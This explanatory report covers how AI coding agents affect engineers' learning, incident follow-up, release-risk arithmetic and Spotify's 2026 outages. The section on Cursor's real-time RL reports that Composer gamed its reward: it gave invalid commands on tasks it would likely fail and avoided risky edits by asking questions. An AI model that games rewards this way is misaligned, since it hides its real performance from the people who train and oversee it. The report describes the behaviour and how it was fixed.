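| The engineer | She may have read a two-line summary | Working out why the price was wrong and where else this could happen |
| The team | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Discussing the fault and remembering it later |
| The agents' written instructions and tests | Nothing, unless someone or some agent added to them | A test with both addresses, or a written rule |
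| The underlying model | Nothing | Its developer training it on cases like this one |

The shop has repaired only one piece of code, so an agent that saves tax rates by postcode next week could make the same mistake.

### What programmers learn with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done through an Anthropic fellowship, tested how AI help affects learning. The participants were 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

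The developers with AI scored about 50% on the quiz on average, and those without it about 65%. (Anthropic gives the second figure as 67%, but the paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill that engineers need most in an incident. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

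Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who just pasted in its code finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers who asked conceptual questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

Later experiments mostly point the same way. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, and Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built the game faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations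 lower on questions about their own code, which would put the average agent user below almost four in five of the chatbot users.

With the agent, novices' code was as accurate as experts', so a team can't tell from the code alone who understands it. Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The students who reviewed changes had also known more at the start, yet they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

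The loss also seems to last for at least two days. In an experiment with 55 students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) found that those using ChatGPT wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%).

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles an incident. Its 35 participants included students and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

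| Code | Average time to write | Planted faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

AI saved participants ten minutes of writing and added about 30 seconds when they searched for faults, which is worthwhile for a piece of code this small. But the last row describes the shop's engineer better, because she saw none of the code the agents wrote overnight. Participants took 2.7 times as long to find each fault in unseen code as in code they had written by hand.

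Not every study finds a loss. An experiment with 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it supplements practice.

The four experiments with the clearest losses used short tasks and models much weaker than those of December 2026. Better agents leave engineers with fewer faults to fix and less practice at fixing them. The experiments are good evidence that people learn less from code they delegate. But none of them followed engineers who looked after a live system for months, so they are weak evidence of how much this reduced learning lengthens real outages.

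A team can cope with some ignorance, since no single engineer understands all of a large system. *Cognitive debt* is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that a team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), practitioners notice the gap when they have to change or explain the code. Responding to an incident also requires them to do this.

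### Storing the lesson in tests and instructions

The shop can keep the lesson without relying on anyone's memory by writing a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned:

1. Recreate the failure from production records, with an order to 1010 Vienna followed by one to 1010 Auckland.
2. Take the correct charge for each order from the courier's price list, not from the code.
3. Run the test on the faulty version and confirm that it fails.
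4. Run it on the repaired version, confirm that it passes and add it to the pipeline.

AI can do much of the work of writing tests. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a tool that turns recorded traffic and a plain-language description into a draft test for an engineer to review. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) recommends generating the test alongside the fix and giving the model both the changed code and the bug report. It found that tests generated this way catch the fault far more reliably than general tests written without knowledge of the fault.

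Skipping the second and third steps can make things worse. AI test generators tend to treat the existing code as correct, and they repair or discard any test that fails. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers put faults into old pull requests and generated tests for them. Some of the tests required the faulty behaviour, and after several later commits, 83–91% of these still passed only on the faulty code. At the shop, a test generated from the 23:00 version might require customers in Auckland to pay Vienna's price. The pipeline would then reject the third agent's fix.

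The regression test covers delivery prices but not tax rates. To cover both, the shop could require that anything saved by postcode also include the country, and add this rule to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read before they start work.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help by giving four agents 138 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with and without the projects' own files. The agents generally followed the instructions, but their success rate rose by only 2.4% with the projects' files and fell slightly with files the agents had written themselves. Both changes could be chance. The agent-written files also raised costs by more than 20%. General descriptions of a project didn't help. The researchers recommend using the files only for specific requirements that agents wouldn't otherwise find, and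 the postcode rule is one. But a team that adds a paragraph after every incident will end up with a long file that makes every task more expensive.

None of these studies measured whether the tests or instructions prevented repeat incidents. An earlier paper, *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), found that 18.8% of incidents closely matched a previous one and 10.7% resembled no earlier incident. Even if tests stopped every close match, they would prevent fewer than one incident in five. Broader rules might also prevent some of the roughly 70% that partly resembled earlier incidents.

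Speed matters in preventing repeat incidents. In a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, 93.8% of those that recurred did so within 20 days, according to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023). One type of incident recurred 11 times in 15 days. A test written on the same day as the fix could catch most repeats, while a monthly review meeting would often come too late.

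Writing the rule may also teach the person who writes it. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI while writing down their unspoken knowledge as standards for agents. In *Your Questions About AI-Assisted Development Answered*, an article for Honeycomb, Parker adds that when an AI gives a junior engineer a wrong answer because nobody documented part of the system, the team has found a gap in its documentation to fill. If an agent writes the rule overnight, the engineer gets neither benefit.

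### Training a model on live use

Cursor has shortened the feedback loop for the model itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the way people use it. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and deploys it if it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

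The improvements were real but small. In a controlled comparison, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first ignored sessions in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer began giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

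This method trains a model to write code that developers accept, which isn't always code that works in production. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If the shop's engineer had accepted the postcode change and the fault had surfaced three weeks later, the model would probably still have been rewarded for the change. To learn from incidents, Cursor would have to link each failure to the edit that caused it, even when the two are weeks apart.

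### Who gains and who gets woken

A team can also fail to learn because some people see the benefits and others see the harm, as Majors argued in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (June 2026). She describes a conference speaker who had used AI to finish year-long rewrites in a few weeks. His colleagues called the same projects a horror show, and some teams were still cleaning up months later. The speaker is a composite of several people, so the story doesn't show how common the problem is.

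Majors thinks the enthusiasts are right to fear faster competitors and the sceptics are right to fear systems that nobody understands. But no natural feedback loop connects the two groups, because the person who causes the extra work often never sees it.

Suppose the shop had no agents to make repairs at night. The engineer who asked for a faster checkout would get one, and a colleague on call would wake at 02:00 to fix the prices. The colleague would learn that the change was dangerous, but the engineer would be the one writing the next request. Facebook largely avoided this problem by putting developers on call for their own changes. Automatic repair lets the colleague sleep, but it also means that the person most likely to complain is no longer involved.

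Majors wants people who announce a success with AI to ask what problems it caused other teams, and people who clean up afterwards to report those problems in the same place. She also suggests asking sceptics what tests or guardrails they would need to feel comfortable shipping code without reading it. She argues that the people who deal with the consequences should generally have the final say over what ships, but that they should also learn the new tools well enough to be credible when they object.

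Majors cites Intercom, now called Fin, as a success. The company says it tripled merged pull requests per person in nine months while downtime fell by 35%. Its code quality had declined for 18 months before tentatively starting to improve. Majors credits the company's existing discipline and fast feedback, so a team without them shouldn't expect the same result.

### Rebuilding understanding from production data

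Charity Majors doubts that engineers need to write code to understand their systems. In a passage her interviewer reads out in Heavybit's *Ep. #10, The System Is More Than the Code with Charity Majors*, she says engineers have "always relied far too heavily on the code" instead of making sense of the system through observability. Ben Sigelman, who helped create Google's tracing system, argues in RunLLM's *The Code Nobody Read Is Already in Production* that when an agent writes the code, there may be nobody who knows why it was designed that way, so engineers have to observe it in production to learn how it behaves.

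The shop's engineer could try this in the morning. She opens the trace of one Auckland order and sees that the price came from a saved copy, not from the courier. She guesses that refunds also use saved prices, and finds two customers who were refunded too little. In 20 minutes she has learned how part of the checkout works without reading its code.

But a trace doesn't show what anyone intended the system to do. If the shop charges Germany and Austria the same price, she can't tell from the trace whether this is a policy or another fault. Knowing the code probably still helps too. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that knowing it deeply let them fix production problems faster.

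The benefit also depends on whether the engineer investigates the incident herself. If she only reads an agent's summary of the telemetry, she is much like the students who accepted edits automatically. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom, so the idea that production data rebuilds understanding is plausible but untested. A team could test it by having engineers investigate minor incidents in some services before seeing the agent's diagnosis, and only read the diagnosis for incidents in others. A month later, the team could plant faults in a test copy of each service and compare how quickly the engineers find them in the two groups.

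## Weighing earlier knowledge against expected loss

A team that releases a change ten days earlier gets ten more days of use and of knowledge, though the knowledge is worth something only if someone acts on it. The team also accepts whatever risk ten more days of testing would have removed. It can compare the two by estimating both in money:

gain = days saved × value of one day

loss = (added chance of failure × share of customers exposed × loss per hour × hours until recovery) + (added chance of an irreversible loss × size of that loss)

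The value of learning something a day sooner depends on what the team would do differently. Suppose a retailer spends $5,000 a day building new features on top of a redesigned checkout, and there is a 40% chance that customers will dislike the redesign and the team will have to discard this work. Learning that a day sooner saves 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000 on average. A 40% chance is realistic, since Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments. But if the retailer would keep the new checkout even if customers disliked it, learning sooner would save nothing.

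Only the risk added by releasing early counts as a loss. If the retailer's change has a 5% chance of failing today and would still have a 2% chance after ten days of testing, releasing it today adds three percentage points of risk.

### A worked example

The dollar figures in this example are hypothetical. An early release saves ten days worth $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total, but adds 3% to the chance of a failure that costs $100,000 an hour when it affects everyone. DORA's sample calculation uses the same hourly cost, but Kodus' *DORA 2026* warns against copying it as a benchmark.

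If all customers get the change at once and recovery takes four hours, the expected loss is

0.03 × 1 × $100,000 × 4 = $12,000

If only 5% of customers get it and recovery takes half an hour, the expected loss is

0.03 × 0.05 × $100,000 × 0.5 = $75

The early release is worthwhile in both cases. Now suppose it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $300 million loss from destroying records that the company can't rebuild. That raises the expected loss by $30,000.

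| Early release | Gain | Expected recoverable loss | Expected irreversible loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, four hours to recover | $20,000 | $12,000 | $0 | +$8,000 |
| To 5%, half an hour to recover | $20,000 | $75 | $0 | +$19,925 |
| To 5%, with a chance of destroying records | $20,000 | $75 | $30,000 | −$10,075 |

The rare loss reverses the answer even though only 5% of customers have the change. Spotify's *What is a Progressive Rollout?* states that "risk scales with exposure", which is true of a broken page. But a canary usually writes to the same database as the old version, so code that serves 5% of customers can delete every customer's records. The formula therefore doesn't multiply the irreversible loss by the share of customers exposed.

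A small risk also grows with repetition. A team that releases 100 times a month, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each time, has an 11% chance of at least one disaster in a year. If agents triple its releases, the chance rises to 30%.

A company may have too little reason to avoid such a loss. If it is worth only $50 million, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $5,000 instead of $30,000. Its customers and creditors bear the rest. The company would therefore gain almost $15,000 on average by releasing early, although the release does more harm than good overall.

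### What a clean record proves

A team that has made 1,000 releases without a disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of disaster above about 0.3% per release. If each release has the same chance p of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean releases is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p = 0.3%. In general, n clean releases put the 95% upper limit on p at about 3 ÷ n.

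| Releases without a disaster | Upper limit on the chance per release | Expected loss at that limit, if a disaster costs $300 million | Time needed at 100 releases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $9 million | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $900,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $30,000 | 25 years |

The true chance of a disaster may be far below the limit, but the team can't establish that from its record alone. After ten months without a disaster, the team still can't rule out an expected loss 45 times its $20,000 gain.

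Spotify makes about 4,500 deployments a day, or roughly 30,000 a week. Even a record that large is evidence only about changes like the ones it contains. Thousands of harmless edits to playlist pages are weak evidence that a change to the billing database is safe, and a record from last year's agents may not apply to this year's.

A team can learn more by splitting the disaster into steps and testing each one. Permanently losing the customer database takes a deletion and a backup that doesn't work. After 3,000 releases that deleted nothing and 300 trial restorations that all succeeded, the team can estimate that the chance of a deletion is below 1 in 1,000 per release and the chance of a failed backup is below 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the chance of permanent loss is below 1 in 100,000 per release, with roughly 90% confidence. Reaching that limit by counting releases alone would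 take about 300,000 of them. But the two aren't always independent. PocketOS kept backups on the same volume as its database, so a single request deleted both.

### Four kinds of system

The same formula gives very different results for hypothetical releases of an internal dashboard, a streaming app and a payment system. Early release saves ten days in each case, but the other figures differ.

| | Internal tool | Streaming app | Payment system |
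|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Added chance of failure | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Share of users exposed | 100% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per hour if everyone is affected | $50 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Hours until recovery | 8 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Expected recoverable loss | $40 | $3,600 | $50 |
| Expected irreversible loss | $0 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Net | +$1,960 | +$195,400 | −$50,050 |

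The internal tool is worth releasing early, even though it is the most likely to fail, but only if it can't change or slow down the systems that customers use.

**The streaming app** is worth releasing early to 1% of users. Releasing it to everyone would cost an expected $360,000, because the company can't remove a faulty version from people's phones. Spotify also releases its app in stages. It says each weekly release carries hundreds of changes to more than 675 million people. According to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*, the app goes to 1% of users on Tuesday and to everyone on Wednesday if nothing alarming appears. Even 1% is more than six million people, so a serious crash should show within the day, but a day is too short to reveal that a feature is slowly driving listeners away.

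**The payment system** has the smallest chance of an ordinary failure, but in the table it also has an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of sending $100 million to the wrong accounts. The company could limit the new code to moving $1 million in total until staff have compared its payments with the bank's records. This would reduce the expected irreversible loss to $1,000, and early release would gain almost $49,000. The limit has to be outside the new code, or the same fault could disable it.

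For a medical device, expected loss is better measured in injuries than in dollars. Suppose releasing an insulin pump update ten days early adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that would seriously injure 100 users, or 0.01 expected injuries. If the update only improves a graph, the maker should wait. But if it fixes a dosing error that injures one person a month, waiting ten days causes about 0.33 expected injuries. Releasing the fix early would then be safer unless it added more than a 1 in 300 chance of the new fault.

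The maker could reduce the risk further by giving the update to 5% of patients first. Those patients would bear the risk for everyone else, so the maker should ask for their consent, which streaming services rarely do for an experiment. A regulator may also require evidence before any release, regardless of what the maker calculates.

### Spotify's 2026 reliability problems

Spotify has published more than most companies about its reliability during a period when AI helped it more than double the number of changes it merged each month. It reports that more than 99% of its engineers use AI coding tools every week, though its code was already growing seven times faster than its number of engineers before it used agents. At 4,500 deployments a day, Spotify would have a serious failure about every two days if just one deployment in 10,000 caused one.

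In September, Singer, who heads technology and platforms at Spotify, wrote that four areas had strained its quality at the same time:

| Area | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Processing new content | Some failures alerted nobody, and capacity was too small for surges in video | Monitoring from upload to publication, more capacity, and priority for new uploads |
| Automated updates | An upgrade passed its checks but failed in production | Stronger safeguards, more rollback capacity, and automated changes only during the responsible team's working hours |
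| Computing capacity | Demand for AI across the industry left less spare capacity for traffic from a failed region | Twice as much reserved capacity at the network's edge, where user traffic enters, and priority for critical services |
| Mobile app | Small declines built up across releases that each looked healthy | Broader guardrail metrics |

Singer blames the pace of change inside and outside Spotify, and says that "AI slop", meaning careless AI output, was not among the causes. When a region fails, Spotify moves its traffic to another one. This used to happen without users noticing, but in 2026 they sometimes noticed because the receiving regions lacked capacity. That shortage is an effect of AI, but it is unrelated to who wrote Spotify's code.

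Like small increases in processor use, small declines in the mobile app's measures can add up. Spotify gives the example of a change that lowers an unwatched measure by 0.2%, too little to stop a release.

### The failure of 24 June

Spotify's fullest account of a single failure is its *Content Ingestion & Podcast Video Incident Report*, which covers video podcasts that should have appeared within minutes but took hours. It attributes the delay to four factors: too little spare capacity for a surge of new videos, a routine job reprocessing old episodes, a recent quality improvement that increased the computing power each video needed, and a scheduling bug that cut throughput by about 10%.

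An imaginary example illustrates how harmless changes can combine. Suppose the system can process 100 episodes an hour and receives 70.

- The bug lowers capacity to 90.
- The quality improvement raises the work to the equivalent of 80.5 episodes.
- The routine job adds work equal to another 15.

Any two of these would leave enough capacity. With all three, 95.5 episodes' worth of work arrives each hour and the system can process only 90, so the queue keeps growing. Creators made the real queue longer by uploading their missing episodes again.

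The formula for one release doesn't include this kind of loss, because the team that improved video quality would have judged its own change low-risk. A canary might have missed it too, since old and new versions that share a queue both slow down.

Slow detection made the failure last longer. The first alerts came at 13:30 UTC, but Spotify did not begin its formal response until 17:34, three minutes after the first report from a creator. It cleared the queues at 01:02 the next day. About four of the eleven and a half hours passed before the company recognised the problem. It has since increased its video-processing capacity by about 67%, fixed the bug and set alerts to go off earlier.

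### Complaints from outside

The most detailed criticism comes from a customer. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, explains why he stopped publishing video episodes of his software-engineering podcast on Spotify after three outages in five weeks:

- On 20 May, his episode took more than two hours to process. Spotify told him that engineers had added a new validation signal without properly connecting it to the code that triggers publication.
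- On 17 June, Spotify as a whole stopped working for him and many others. Spotify, in a list of issues that users had reported, dates the downtime to 16 June and calls it short-lived.
- On 24 June, publishing failed again.

He asked for a review of the third outage and left three weeks later, when he still hadn't received one. Spotify later published a review whose timeline put the automated alerts before the first customer report. His own email proved that this order was wrong, and Spotify corrected the timeline after he complained.

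Gergely suspects that Spotify's leaders have put AI ahead of reliability, although Singer told him in March that the company puts reliability far ahead of AI adoption. Gergely quotes a summary of a podcast in which the company says 73% of its pull requests are AI-assisted, and observes that all the talk is about using AI.

Users also complained about the app. Android Authority's *Frustrated with recent Spotify updates?* (2026) linked unpopular updates to a statement by Spotify's co-chief executive that its best developers had not written a line of code since December. This is weak evidence, because the article also counts more than 50 features and changes that Spotify shipped in 2025, mostly before December.

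Spotify admits in its incident report that it "fell short repeatedly this summer", but the cause is disputed, and neither side has published figures that could settle it. Gergely infers the company's priorities from what its executives talk about. Singer says AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse, but gives no failure rates for changes made with and without AI. Spotify sells Honk, its coding agent, and the software that manages automated changes, so it has a commercial reason to defend them. The 20 May fault was an ordinary mistake in a code change, and Spotify hasn't said whether an agent wrote that change.

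The complaints do describe a harm that a company can easily leave out of its calculation. When an episode appears hours late, the creator loses listeners on launch day and may get no explanation. Spotify learned about its processing system from these failures, but creators bore much of the loss.

### When the inputs are guesses

An engineer may object that nobody knows the chance of failure or the cost of an hour's outage, so the formula only makes guesses look precise. Google's reliability engineers faced this problem when they ranked risks for customers. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, describes how they first sorted risks into a grid by likelihood and impact. Most landed in the same cell, and the grid didn't settle whether a rare catastrophe mattered more than a frequent nuisance. They replaced it with a formula:

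minutes lost per year = (minutes to detect + minutes to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected

Suppose a service has a bad release every 30 days, and each one takes 10 minutes to detect and 50 to repair and affects 20% of users. Weighted by the share of users affected, the expected loss is 146 minutes a year. A 99.9% availability target allows about 526 minutes of downtime a year. Google typically treats a single risk as unacceptable if it uses more than a quarter of that allowance, or about 131 minutes here. If each bad release reached only 5% of users, the expected loss would fall to 37 minutes.

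Brown accepts that most inputs rest on intuition and experience, and recommends estimates that are probably right to within a factor of ten. Brown (2018) adds in conference slides that reliability engineers often find dollar costs hard to estimate, which is a reason to count minutes of downtime instead.

Rough estimates are often enough. In the worked example, the expected loss from releasing to 5% of customers was $75. Even if that estimate were 100 times too low, the true loss would be $7,500, still well below the $20,000 gain. Releasing to everyone is a closer decision, because doubling the $12,000 loss would reverse it.

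For the irreversible loss, a tenfold error in the estimated probability can change the decision. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $300 million is an expected loss of $300,000, while a 1 in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of $3,000. The team can't narrow down the probability from its own record of releases. It will usually do better to reduce the possible loss, for instance by keeping backups where the agent can't delete them, than to spend weeks refining the estimate. Google's formula doesn't help here because it counts minutes of downtime, not lost records.

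People who want to release can also choose inputs that favour releasing. A team can limit this by writing down its estimates beforehand and checking them later. A team that predicts a 3% chance of failure for each of 200 releases should expect about six failures. If 14 fail, its estimates were too optimistic.

### When waiting is dangerous

Delay is itself risky when a change closes a security hole, because attackers can use the hole until the company installs the patch. AI has made patching more urgent by helping both defenders and attackers find holes. The cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth wrote in a November 2026 thread, which Menon reposted, that people were discovering three times as many severe vulnerabilities as a year earlier, and that attackers started exploiting them, on average, a week before a fix was available.

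Perlroth's thread gives no source for either number, and an average can be misleading. If attackers exploit nine holes three days after the fix is released and one hole 97 days before, the average is also minus seven days, yet companies that install the fixes quickly would be protected from nine of the ten.

Fast patches can also cause outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked their November outages to hurried repairs of security holes that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical teams rushing to install patches, some of which made systems fail. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to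 patch quickly raises the risk of downtime if the people installing the patches aren't careful.

A company can weigh the risk of leaving a security hole open against the risk that the patch causes an outage. Suppose the hole has a 1% chance each day of leading to an attack that costs $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000 a day. The patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000 an hour and takes four hours to repair. Three days of tests would reveal any fault in the patch, and so would running it on 5% of the servers for an hour.

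| Plan | Expected loss from attacks | Expected loss from outages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every server now | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Patch 5% of servers, wait an hour, then patch the rest | about $2,100 | $100 | about $2,200 |
| Test for three days, then patch | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

Three days of testing is by far the worst plan here. For a security hole that attackers can hardly reach, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each day, testing would cost only $1,500 and be better than patching everything at once. The one-hour trial would still be best, at about $120.

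The trial works only if the fault appears within the hour and on the servers the company chose. At the National Security Agency, some systems failed to restart after the patches, so a trial that included one of them could have revealed the problem within minutes.
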